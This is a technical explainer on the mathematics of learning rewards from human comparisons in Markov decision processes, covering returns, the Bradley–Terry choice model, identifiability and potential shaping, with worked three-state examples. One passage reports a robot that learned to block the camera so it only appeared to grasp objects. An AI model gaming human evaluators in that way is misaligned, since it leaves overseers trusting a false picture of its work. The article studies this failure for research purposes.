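# Markov decision processes with discounted returns as the formal setting for learning rewards from human feedback

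## The model: states, returns, policies and human comparisons

Reward learning from human feedback is a group of machine-learning methods that infer a numerical objective from people's judgments or behaviour and then train an agent to pursue it. Most of its theory uses the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment, where what happens next depends on the current situation and the agent's action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, the designer supplies a reward, a number that measures how good each situation is. In reward learning, the learner must infer the reward from feedback alone, and much of the theory concerns the extent to which unlimited feedback could determine it. The answers depend heavily on how the model defines an episode, a reward and a human choice.

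Researchers learn rewards from human feedback because good rewards are hard to write. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over its sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. People cannot always demonstrate the task instead, for example when the robot has many joints and an unhuman shape, but they can still recognise a good attempt. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They fitted a reward to the answers and trained the agent on it while collecting more comparisons. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons,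 which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip. Earlier work on the idea includes two 2012 papers, one by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag and one by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, but the 2017 paper brought it to large neural networks, and later theory of comparisons mostly starts from its formulation. Rewards are still hard to write. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a language model to write rewards for pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway driving, and found that an extremely detailed description of the desired reward often gave no better result than no description at all.

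### Environment, reward and return

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the finite-horizon model using a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions. A state describes the whole situation at one step, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates these terms with a thermostat, whose states are room temperatures and whose two actions turn the heater on and off.

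The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. A heated room warms and an unheated one cools, at rates that the thermostat cannot change. The process is called "Markov" because, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on anything earlier. Whether this holds depends partly on what the state includes. If a room warmed faster once its radiators were hot, room temperature alone would not be enough to predict the next state, and the modeller would have to add the temperature of the radiators.

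A start distribution P0 gives the probability that an episode begins in each state. Each episode lasts a fixed number of steps T, called the horizon, and so passes through T + 1 states, s0 to sT.

The reward function R assigns a real number R(s) to each state s. For the thermostat, Lambert uses 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. In reward learning, R represents what the human evaluator wants, and the learner never observes it. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight of later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t. With γ = 0.5, a reward at step 2 has a quarter of the weight it would have at step 0. With γ = 1, rewards at all steps have equal weight.

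A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s. A policy may be deterministic or stochastic, but in this version of the model its probabilities do not depend on the step number or on earlier states.

When the agent follows a policy for one episode, the result is a state sequence s0, s1, ..., sT, also called a trajectory. Its return G is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

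G(s0, ..., sT) = R(s0) + γR(s1) + γ²R(s2) + ... + γ^T R(sT)

A return belongs to one sequence. Scoring a policy takes an average over all the sequences that the policy might produce, and so requires the probability of each one. That probability is P0(s0) multiplied by one factor for every step, where the factor for the step from s_t to s_{t+1} is the sum over actions a of π(a | s_t) × P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a). (The sum is there because a sequence in this model records states only, and two different actions can lead to the same next state.) Writing P^π for the resulting probabilities, the policy score J is the expected return:

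J(π) = sum over all sequences of P^π(sequence) × G(sequence)

Researchers call this on-policy evaluation because the weights in the average come from the policy being evaluated. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J.

Many sequences can never happen. Lang and colleagues count a sequence as possible if it has positive probability under a policy that gives every action some chance in every state. All such policies give positive probability to the same sequences, so the set of possible sequences depends only on the environment and the horizon. People in this model compare only possible sequences, so the reward of a state that no possible sequence visits never enters the returns they compare.

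### A three-state example

An environment with three states, A, B and C, is small enough to work out by hand. Every episode starts in A, where the agent can stay, which keeps it in A, or go, which takes it to B. From B it moves to C whatever it does, and it then remains in C. The rewards are 0 for A, −1 for B and 4 for C, so the agent must take a negative reward in B to reach the positive reward in C. The discount factor is 0.5 and the horizon is 2.

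The states A, B and C can form 27 sequences of length three, but only three of these are possible. For instance, BCC starts in the wrong state, and ACC contains a jump from A to C that no action produces. The table gives the return of each possible sequence and its probability under a policy that selects each of the two actions in A with probability 1/2.

| Sequence | Return G | Probability under the coin-toss policy |
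|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0 | 0.25 |
| AAB | 0 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25 | 0.25 |
| ABC | 0 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 4 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

AAB has the lowest return because the agent incurs the penalty for entering B and the episode ends before it reaches C. The coin-toss policy has a score of 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−0.25) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1875. A policy that always goes produces ABC every time and scores 0.5, the highest score any policy can achieve here.

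### Human comparisons

To learn R from comparisons one needs an assumption about how a person's choices relate to it. The usual one is the Boltzmann comparison model. A person who sees two state sequences, x and y, prefers x with probability

P(x preferred to y) = σ(β × (G(x) − G(y))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in return into a probability between 0 and 1, with equal returns giving one half. The positive number β sets how reliable the choices are. When β is near zero, the person chooses almost at random, and as β grows, they almost always choose the sequence with the higher return. For a given β, the person is most likely to choose the worse sequence when the difference in return is smallest. In the three-state example with β = 1, a person prefers ABC to AAA with probability 0.62, ABC to AAB with probability 0.68 and AAA to AAB with probability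 0.56. With β = 10, these probabilities are about 0.993, 0.999 and 0.92.

Christiano and colleagues took this form from Bradley and Terry, who proposed it in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. They liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a game. Their version differs from the formula above in several details. Raters compared short pieces of trajectories, called segments, which generally began in different states. Rewards within a segment were not discounted. Because human raters sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, the algorithm assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, so the predicted error rate never falls below 5%, whereas the pure Boltzmann model has no such minimum.

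Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow this model in practice, but defend it as an optimistic simplification because they expect real feedback to cause problems at least as bad as those they derive. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) compares the return-based rule with a rival based on regret, in which choices depend on how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. The return-based rule is still in common use. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), for example, starts from a finite-horizon process with a discount factor and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the discounted rewards of segments, though its reward depends on the action as well as the state.

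### What unlimited comparisons could determine

Theorists often set aside how many comparisons a learner needs and assume that people compare every pair of possible sequences infinitely many times, so that the frequencies of their choices converge to the exact probabilities. A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with those probabilities. If a quantity is not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not determine it, and a better algorithm can do so only by adding an assumption.

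*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes this idea precise by treating a source of feedback as a function f from a reward to the data that a person with that reward would generate in the limit of infinite data. The feedback cannot distinguish two rewards if f gives the same data for both. It determines the reward "up to" a family of transformations if two rewards give the same data exactly when some transformation in the family turns one into the other. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward will be used to compute, such as an optimal policy. If g is the function that computes this from the reward, the feedback is sufficient when any two rewards with the same value of f also have the same value of g.

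The question of whether comparisons can identify the reward tends to cover three questions with different answers: whether the choice probabilities determine the return of every possible sequence, whether they determine the reward of every state, and whether they determine which policies are best.

Comparison probabilities determine returns up to one additive constant, provided that the learner knows β. Each value of σ corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so a probability of 0.62 between ABC and AAA means that their returns differ by 0.5. The constant remains unknown because returns of 0, −0.25 and 0.5 give the same probabilities as returns of 100, 99.75 and 100.5. This result does not require a return to be a sum of rewards. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) makes the same observation for arbitrary values assigned to whole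 trajectories.

Comparisons cannot fully determine the rewards on individual states. If all three rewards in the example rise by 1, to 1, 0 and 5, every return rises by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 and no choice probability changes, so even unlimited comparisons cannot tell the two sets of rewards apart. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their fitted rewards to an average of zero because the data did not determine the rewards' overall level. Other environments may permit further changes to the rewards that leave choice probabilities the same, depending on which states their possible sequences visit and when. The finding that several rewards can explain the same evidence is old; *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) traces it to Ng and Russell's work in 2000 on inferring rewards from behaviour.

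Adding a constant to every return does not change which policy is best. It adds the same constant to every policy's score, because the probabilities in the average sum to 1, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A learner that cannot tell whether the rewards are 0, −1, 4 or 1, 0, 5 will still conclude that the agent should go to B at once. Lang and colleagues conclude more generally that Boltzmann comparisons of fully observed sequences completely determine the optimal policy.

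The converse does not hold. Suppose C were worth 40. The return of ABC would be 9.5 and people would almost always choose it over AAA, yet the best policy would be the same as before. Knowing the best policy therefore gives less information than knowing the returns, and knowing the returns up to a constant gives less information than knowing the reward. The ambiguity in the reward is harmless if the goal is only to train an agent in the environment that the comparisons came from. It may matter a good deal if the goal is to interpret the learned reward as a statement of human values, or to use it in an environment with different transitions.

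### The main alternatives

Each assumption has a common alternative. Skalse and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues put the reward on transitions, R(s, a, s′), so it can depend on the action and on where the action led. The designer of the three-state example could then penalize the agent for going rather than for being in B. But this makes the space of candidate rewards far larger. With three states and two actions, a reward on transitions has 18 entries, while a reward on states has three. There are also more ways to change the entries without changing the feedback.

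Whether the model needs a discount factor γ depends on the horizon. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain that if episodes never end, γ has to be below 1 to guarantee a finite sum. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected return then cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 for γ = 0.5 and 100 for γ = 0.99. If episodes end after a fixed number of steps, the sum is finite without discounting, so Chen and colleagues drop γ and let the policy, rewards and transition probabilities differ from step to step. The reason to set γ below 1 in a finite-horizon model is therefore to give earlier rewards more weight. Christiano and colleagues note that omitting the discount factor treats the human as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that it would be just as reasonable to include one or infer it from the human's choices. Lambert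 explains that work on language models usually sets γ to 1 because the reward applies to a whole response.

The assumption that the human sees every state is perhaps the hardest to defend in practice. In one of the 2017 experiments OpenAI described, a robot meant to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. To cover such cases, Lang and colleagues assume that the human sees a sequence of observations, forms a belief about the underlying states, and compares expected returns under that belief. Under this model, the guarantee about the optimal policy can fail.

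| Assumption | Main alternative | Works that use the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The reward depends on the state, R(s) | The reward depends on the transition, R(s, a, s′) | Skalse and colleagues; Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues |
| Every episode lasts T steps | Episodes have no end, and γ is below 1 | Skalse and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Later rewards count for less | All steps count equally, γ = 1 | Christiano and colleagues, within clips; Lambert, for language models |
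| The human sees every state | The human sees observations and forms a belief about the states | Lang and colleagues, in their main analysis |

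## What comparisons reveal about returns

A short proof shows that Boltzmann comparisons determine returns up to one additive constant. Lang and colleagues credit it to Skalse and colleagues, who compare every sequence with one fixed reference sequence. The proof assumes that the learner knows β, that people compare enough pairs, and that the noise in their choices follows the logistic function exactly. If β is unknown, the learner may be unable to determine the scale of the returns. If people compare too few pairs, it may be unable to relate the returns of one group of sequences to those of another. If the noise does not follow the logistic function, it may learn only the order of the returns.

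### From choice probabilities to returns

Let p be the probability that a person prefers sequence x to sequence y, and let d be the difference G(x) − G(y). Under the Boltzmann model, p = 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), so the probability of the opposite choice is 1 − p = e^(−βd)/(1 + e^(−βd)). Dividing p by 1 − p gives the odds, which simplify to e^(βd). Taking the natural logarithm and dividing by β gives

G(x) − G(y) = (1/β) × ln(p/(1 − p))

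The learner knows everything on the right-hand side. The formula always works, because finite returns keep p strictly between 0 and 1.

If c is the unknown return of any chosen reference sequence, the formula gives the return of every other sequence as c plus a known difference. Only c remains unknown, and no comparison can reveal it because choice probabilities depend only on differences between returns.

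For the three-state example with β = 1, the calculation looks like this:

| Comparison | Probability p | Odds p/(1 − p) | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC over AAA | 0.622 | 1.65 | 0.50 |
| ABC over AAB | 0.679 | 2.12 | 0.75 |
| AAA over AAB | 0.562 | 1.28 | 0.25 |

With AAA as the reference, the returns are c + 0.5 for ABC, c for AAA and c − 0.25 for AAB. Setting c to 0 gives the true returns.

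This calculation did not use the comparison of ABC with AAB, so that comparison can serve as a check. The model predicts a difference of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which matches the table. If people had chosen ABC over AAB only 55% of the time, no set of returns could have explained all three probabilities. The number of such checks grows quickly with the number of sequences. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, that n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, while the model has only n − 1 free numbers to fit them with. For ten sequences, the model must fit 45 probabilities with nine differences.

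Skalse and colleagues also describe a case in which comparisons determine even the constant. If rewards belong to transitions and people can compare a single transition with an empty fragment, the empty fragment has a return of zero by definition, so every other return can be measured relative to it. This does not work when rewards belong to states, because even the shortest sequence contains a state of unknown reward.

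### Unknown β and the scale of returns

The reliability of the raters, β, is rarely known, and without it the log-odds give only the product β × (G(x) − G(y)). The probabilities in the table fit returns of 0.5, 0 and −0.25 with β = 1 and returns of 0.05, 0 and −0.025 with β = 10 equally well. The comparisons therefore determine the ratios between gaps in return, but not their sizes. In both cases, the gap between ABC and AAA is twice the gap between AAA and AAB.

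Multiplying every return by ten multiplies every policy's score by ten, so it does not change which policy is chosen in the same environment. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) mostly omit β for a similar reason, since rescaling the reward has the same effect on choices as changing β. They note that β becomes useful again when the training objective contains other terms, which a rescaled reward might disturb.

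Scale matters when someone combines the learned returns with a quantity that has its own units. Suppose the designer of the three-state example subtracts a penalty of 0.3 from the return of any episode in which the agent leaves A. If ABC's return before the penalty is 0.5 higher than AAA's, leaving is still better by 0.2. If it is only 0.05 higher, the agent should stay. The comparisons are consistent with both differences, so they don't determine whether the agent should leave.

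Mixing several rewards raises a similar problem. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) models a user's preferences as a weighted sum of rewards and shows that choices depend only on each weight divided by a temperature τ, which plays the role of 1/β, so doubling the weights and the temperature together has no effect on choices. The paper removes this ambiguity by requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. For example, if the fitted ratios are 3 and 1, the weights must be 0.75 and 0.25 and the temperature 0.25. Estimating these ratios requires comparisons in which the component rewards vary independently, because no number of choices could separate the weights of two components that always rose and fell together.

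The other important case is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is standard in training language models. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) gives the best policy under the usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Each option's probability under this policy is its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/penalty weight), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two options are equally likely under the reference policy and the penalty weight is 0.5, the trained policy chooses the better one with probability 0.73 when their rewards differ by 0.5, but only 0.52 when they differ by 0.05.

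Kallus notes that the problem goes away if the designer fixes a limit on total divergence instead of the penalty weight. With a limit of 0.11, the policy chooses the better option with probability 0.73 on either scale, because the penalty weight at which the policy reaches the limit shrinks along with the rewards.

Absolute ratings can restore the scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that the value of a response varies around a mean r with a standard deviation s, following a normal distribution. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish this model from one in which every r and s is twice as large. The researchers therefore add two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether its value reaches a low threshold τ1 and a high threshold τ2. The probability of passing a threshold reveals how many standard deviations the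 mean lies above it, so the two labels give two equations:

z1 = (r − τ1)/s and z2 = (r − τ2)/s

If a response's score is normally distributed with mean r and standard deviation s, both can be recovered from how often it passes two thresholds, τ1 and τ2. Let z1 and z2 be the standard normal quantiles of the two pass rates. Then s = (τ2 − τ1)/(z1 − z2) and r = τ1 + s × z1. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1 and the response passes them 84% and 50% of the time, then z1 is about 1 and z2 is 0, so r and s are both about 1. A single threshold would not be enough, because a mean one unit above it with a standard deviation of 1 gives the same pass rate as a mean two units above it with a standard deviation of 2.

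The recovered scale is only as meaningful as the thresholds. In experiments on real preference data, Fang and colleagues took the labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. They set the thresholds at chosen percentiles of those models' scores, so the units came from the scoring system.

### Comparing only some pairs

The proof does not need every pair to be compared, because differences in return add up along a chain of comparisons. The comparisons form a graph with a point for each sequence and a line between any two sequences that people have compared. If the graph is connected, meaning that the lines give a path between any two points, only one constant remains free. Otherwise, each connected group has its own free constant.

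An extra constant can make it impossible to find the best policy. Suppose people compare ABC with AAB but never compare either with AAA. The learner finds out that the return of ABC is 0.75 higher than that of AAB, but the return of AAA could be anything. The agent should stay in A if that return is very high and leave if it is very low.

Extra constants are harmless when the groups correspond to starting states. Suppose some episodes start in B and produce BCC, which has a return of −1 + 2 + 1 = 2, and people compare only sequences with the same start, as raters of language models usually compare answers to the same prompt. There is then one constant for sequences from A and another for sequences from B. Since no policy can influence where an episode starts, adding 5 to every return from B raises the score of every policy by 5 × P0(B), and the best policy stays the same. The learner just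 cannot say whether it is better to start in A or in B. (This count treats returns as unrelated numbers. If they must be sums of rewards on states, sequences from different starts share some of those rewards, which can tie the constants together, as it does here.)

With a finite number of comparisons, the best-fitting values are finite and unique only if, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. This condition is stricter than requiring a connected graph. Ford proved the result in 1957, and the Bradley–Terry survey by Fang and colleagues cites it. An item that has never lost violates the condition, and raising its value always improves the fit. In the three-state example with β = 10, suppose people compare ABC 100 times with each of the other two sequences. The chance that ABC wins all 200 comparisons is about 48%, and in that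 case its fitted return grows without limit. Adding a penalty on large values makes the fitted return finite, but the penalty then determines how far it is above the others.

Accuracy also depends on how well connected the comparisons are. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) measure connectivity as how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter in testing. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of these, UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP, which had by far the highest connectivity to the test data, reached 78% accuracy. Models trained on two safety-focused datasets reached 74% and 75%, even though those datasets had larger typical reward gaps. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82%, with lower connectivity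 than SHP but larger gaps, so connectivity explains only part of the result.

### Perfect choices and the gamble

Comparisons from a person who never makes mistakes reveal only the order of the returns, no matter how many we collect. Such a person prefers ABC to AAA every time, whether the return of ABC is higher by 0.5 or by 500.

In the three-state example, the order of the sequences is enough to determine the best policy, because a policy can produce the top-ranked sequence, ABC, every time. If AAB ranked first, the best policy would also depend on how much better AAB was than the alternatives, because a policy that cannot take the step number into account produces AAB at most a quarter of the time.

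Knox and colleagues give a simple example in which chance in the environment causes the problem. The agent can take a safe action with a return of 0 or a risky action that leads to either a win or a return of −10, each with probability 1/2. The table compares a win worth 11 with a win worth 9, and its last row shows what a Boltzmann chooser with β = 0.1 would do.

| | Win worth 11 | Win worth 9 |
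|---|---|---|
| Perfect chooser's order | win, safe, loss | win, safe, loss |
| Expected return of the risky action | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best action | risky | safe |
| Probability that a Boltzmann chooser prefers the win to the safe outcome | 0.750 | 0.711 |

A learner with only the perfect choices cannot tell which action is best, no matter how many it collects. Knox and colleagues observe that this problem goes away if people judge the quality of the decision instead of its outcome, which is the idea behind their regret-based model.

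Another solution is to ask people to compare lotteries, in which chance decides which sequence they get. Skalse and colleagues use von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem to prove that perfect choices between lotteries determine returns up to an additive constant and a positive scale. In Knox's example, it is enough to offer a choice between the gamble and the safe outcome, because a person takes the gamble if the win is worth 11 and declines it if the win is worth 9. Lotteries can also measure the gaps between returns. In the three-state example, a person is indifferent between AAA and a lottery that gives ABC with probability 1/3 and AAB otherwise, so the return of AAA lies a third of the way from AAB to ABC. Lotteries leave the same ambiguity as Boltzmann comparisons with unknown β, and this ambiguity does not affect which policy is best.

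A problem similar to the gamble's arises whenever an agent must use one strategy in situations it cannot tell apart. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two language models on three prompts. The first model is slightly better on two of them, with gains worth 0.2 each, and the second avoids a dangerous medical error on the third, a gain worth 100. Counting wins favours the first model, although the second has the larger total gain. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model from such win-or-lose data.

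Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show how large the loss can be. They describe a language model as a set of strategies and a rule for assigning queries to them, and assume there are far more queries than the rule can distinguish. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, there is always some objective for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The strategies passed over tend to be rarely the best on any single query but good overall. This is a worst-case result and does not show that typical training runs lose this much.

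### How much depends on the form of the noise

A Boltzmann chooser reveals more than a perfect one because it makes mistakes less often as the gap in return grows, so the learner can infer the size of the gap from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise lack this property. If a person chose wrongly 10% of the time regardless of the gap, the learner could infer only the order of the returns, as with a perfect chooser.

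Measuring large gaps this way takes a lot of data. With β = 1, a person would wrongly prefer the safe outcome to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, which is too few to estimate such a rate. In practice, learning a reward therefore requires pooling evidence across similar pairs.

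Converting error rates to gaps also requires the right curve. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) gives an example with three outcomes. People prefer the first to the second with probability 0.7, the second to the third with probability 0.8, and the first to the third with probability 0.903. The logistic curve fits these probabilities if the outcomes have values of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Another increasing curve, which is linear up to a gap of 0.3 and less steep beyond it, fits the same probabilities with values of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

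Now let the agent choose between the second outcome, which is worth 0 under both curves, and a gamble that gives the first outcome with probability 0.61 and the third with probability 0.39. The gamble is worth −0.024 under the logistic curve and +0.005 under the other, so the best action depends on the curve. (The paper prints these probabilities in reverse, but that would make the gamble worse under both curves.) The three choice probabilities are also mutually consistent under the logistic model, so data can pass the check described earlier even if the logistic curve is wrong. In this example the error would rarely matter, since the best action differs between the curves only when the chance of the first outcome is between about 0.60 and 0.62. A curve further from the truth could cause mistakes over a wider range.

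Comparisons that cover a wider variety of reward gaps can make the learned reward depend less on the assumed curve. Kallus assumes that choices depend only on the difference in reward, through some unknown increasing curve. Any rival explanation of the data must replace each difference d with some increasing function m(d). The gap between the first and third of three options is the sum of the two gaps between neighbours, so m must satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). If people compare options with a sufficiently complete range of gaps, the only increasing functions that satisfy this are multiplications by a constant. The learner then recovers the differences up to an unknown scale, as it does when β is unknown. An environment with finitely many sequences has finitely many gaps, so it cannot meet Kallus's condition exactly, although a large variety of gaps leaves less room for rival curves.

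*Sign-SZPO* (2025) avoids the curve by estimating only which of two policies has the higher value and moving toward that policy. The three-outcome example shows that comparisons of trajectories do not always reveal which policy has the higher value, so a guarantee for such a method needs further conditions.

A standard learner produces values even when no set of returns fits the choices. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learner converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The learned values can therefore depend on which pairs were collected. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was correct and 6.6 when it was not, although the fitted values approached the same target in both cases.

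Whitfill and Slocum raise a more basic objection: how often people choose something may not measure how important it is. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Boltzmann model would treat the two improvements as about equally valuable. They asked five people how much they would pay for the better of two responses, and collected over 25,000 answers. A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts in new examples with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Because the test used the same kind of answer as the training data, it shows that people's stated amounts are fairly consistent and that choices are a poor substitute for them, but not that the amounts, which nobody had to pay, measure value accurately.

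## When returns determine the reward on each state

Comparisons determine the return of every possible sequence up to one constant, but different rewards can add up to the same returns. Whether they do depends on which states the possible sequences visit and at which steps. For rewards on states over a fixed horizon, one can check this by writing the visits in a matrix and finding its rank.

### The return matrix

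The return matrix Γ, which Lang and colleagues use to turn rewards into returns, has one row for each possible sequence and one column for each state. Each entry is the discounted number of visits that the sequence makes to the state:

Γ(sequence, s) = sum of γ^t over all steps t at which s_t = s

Multiplying Γ by the list of rewards R gives the list of returns, G = ΓR. For the three-state example with horizon 2 and γ = 0.5, the matrix is:

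| Sequence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |
| AAB | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ABC | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Every row has the same sum, 1 + γ + ... + γ^T (here 1.75), because each step adds its weight to exactly one column. Adding a constant to every reward therefore shifts all returns by the same amount and leaves comparisons between them unchanged.

If two rewards R and R̃ produce the same choice probabilities, their returns differ by some constant c′. Dividing c′ by the row sum gives a number c, and adding c to every entry of R raises all its returns by c′. The reward R̃ − R − c therefore gives every possible sequence a return of zero. Conversely, adding a reward with all-zero returns to R changes no return and so no choice probability. Comparisons therefore determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the only reward with all-zero returns is zero itself. This is equivalent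 to Γ having full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. Lang and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers people who see only part of the state.

The three-state matrix has full column rank, and its triangular shape makes the rewards easy to compute. With returns of 0, −0.25 and 0.5, the first row gives R(A) = 0/1.75 = 0. The second gives R(B) = (−0.25 − 1.5 × 0)/0.25 = −1, and the third gives R(C) = (0.5 − 0 + 0.5)/0.25 = 4.

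This works because each sequence in the list AAA, AAB, ABC contains exactly one state not in the earlier ones, so each row adds one equation with one new unknown. Whenever such a list covers all the states, Γ has full column rank. The transition probabilities don't affect the rank, since Γ depends only on which sequences are possible. A state that no possible sequence visits has a column of zeros, so the criterion can only hold for the states that episodes reach.

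Even with full rank, small errors in the estimated returns can produce large errors in the estimated rewards. In the example, R(C) − R(A) equals four times the gap in return between ABC and AAA minus eight times the gap between AAB and AAA. If the learner's estimate of each gap is off by 0.05, its estimate of C's reward relative to A's can be off by 0.6. Rewards are especially hard to estimate for states that episodes visit only late, because the learner has to divide by a high power of γ, which is a small number.

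At horizon 2 there are as many sequences as states, so some reward on states fits any three returns whatsoever. The comparisons determine the reward but can't test whether people really add up discounted rewards on states. Horizon 3 makes a test possible. The four possible sequences are AAAA, AAAB, AABC and ABCC, and the row for ABCC equals three times the row for AABC minus twice the row for AAAB. The gap in return between ABCC and AABC must therefore be twice the gap between AABC and AAAB. With the true rewards, these gaps are 0.75 and 0.375. If the log-odds of people's choices do not have this ratio, no reward on states explains them. (The factor of 2 is 1/γ, so the test assumes that the learner knows the discount factor.)

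### An environment where comparisons are not enough

Suppose every episode starts in A, moves to B or C as the agent chooses, and then ends. The horizon is 1 and γ is again 0.5. There are two possible sequences and three states:

| Sequence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AC | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Two rows cannot determine three unknowns. Adding 1 to the reward of A and subtracting 2 from the rewards of B and C changes the return of either sequence by 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. If the true rewards are 0, −1 and 4, the learner might equally well arrive at 1, −3 and 2, or at 2, −5 and 0. All three sets of rewards give AB a return of −0.5 and AC a return of 2. In each set, C is better than B by 5, which is all the agent needs to know to choose between them. But A is worse than C in the first two sets and better than C in the third.

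The same problem arises in any environment where each state can occur at only one step, for example because the state includes a clock. Raising the reward of every state at step t by 1 and lowering the reward of every state at step t + 1 by 1/γ leaves every return the same. An episode with T + 1 steps allows T independent changes of this kind, in addition to the usual constant.

Rewards that depend on the step have this ambiguity in every environment. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses such rewards and defines the return as an undiscounted sum over every combination of state, action and step. Raising all rewards at the first step by 0.1 and lowering all rewards at the second by 0.1 then leaves every return the same. The paper's rewards must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the size of such changes but usually does not rule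 them out. The three-state example can have a unique answer only under the ordinary assumption that a state has the same reward at every step.

Lazzati and Metelli observe that when several rewards fit the data, most algorithms pick an arbitrary one and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error over all the rewards that fit. Suppose that in the two-sequence environment the learner is told that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the returns of AB and AC are 0.6 and 0.8. The reward of A could then be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. The robust estimate is 0.45, which is wrong by at most 0.15. The rewards of B and C differ by 0.4 under every reward that fits, so a learner that uses only this difference has no error.

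### Potential shaping

The change (1, −2, −2) is an instance of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999 as a way to give a learning agent hints without changing what it should ultimately do. The designer picks any function Φ on states, called the potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each transition from s to s′. Over an episode of T transitions, the discounted sum of these additions is

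−Φ(s0) + γΦ(s1) − γΦ(s1) + γ²Φ(s2) − ... + γ^T Φ(s_T)

The intermediate potentials cancel, so the sum is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s0). The total depends only on where the episode starts and ends, much as the height gained on a walk does not depend on the route. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes this analogy exact by treating shaping as a gradient on a graph of states. It also gives a rule for picking one standard reward from each family of rewards that differ only by shaping.

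In the two-sequence environment, ending an episode counts as moving to a final state with potential 0. If Φ is 0 for A and 2 for both B and C, the addition in A is 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 whichever state comes next, and the addition in B or C is 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2. These are the same three additions that left every return unchanged.

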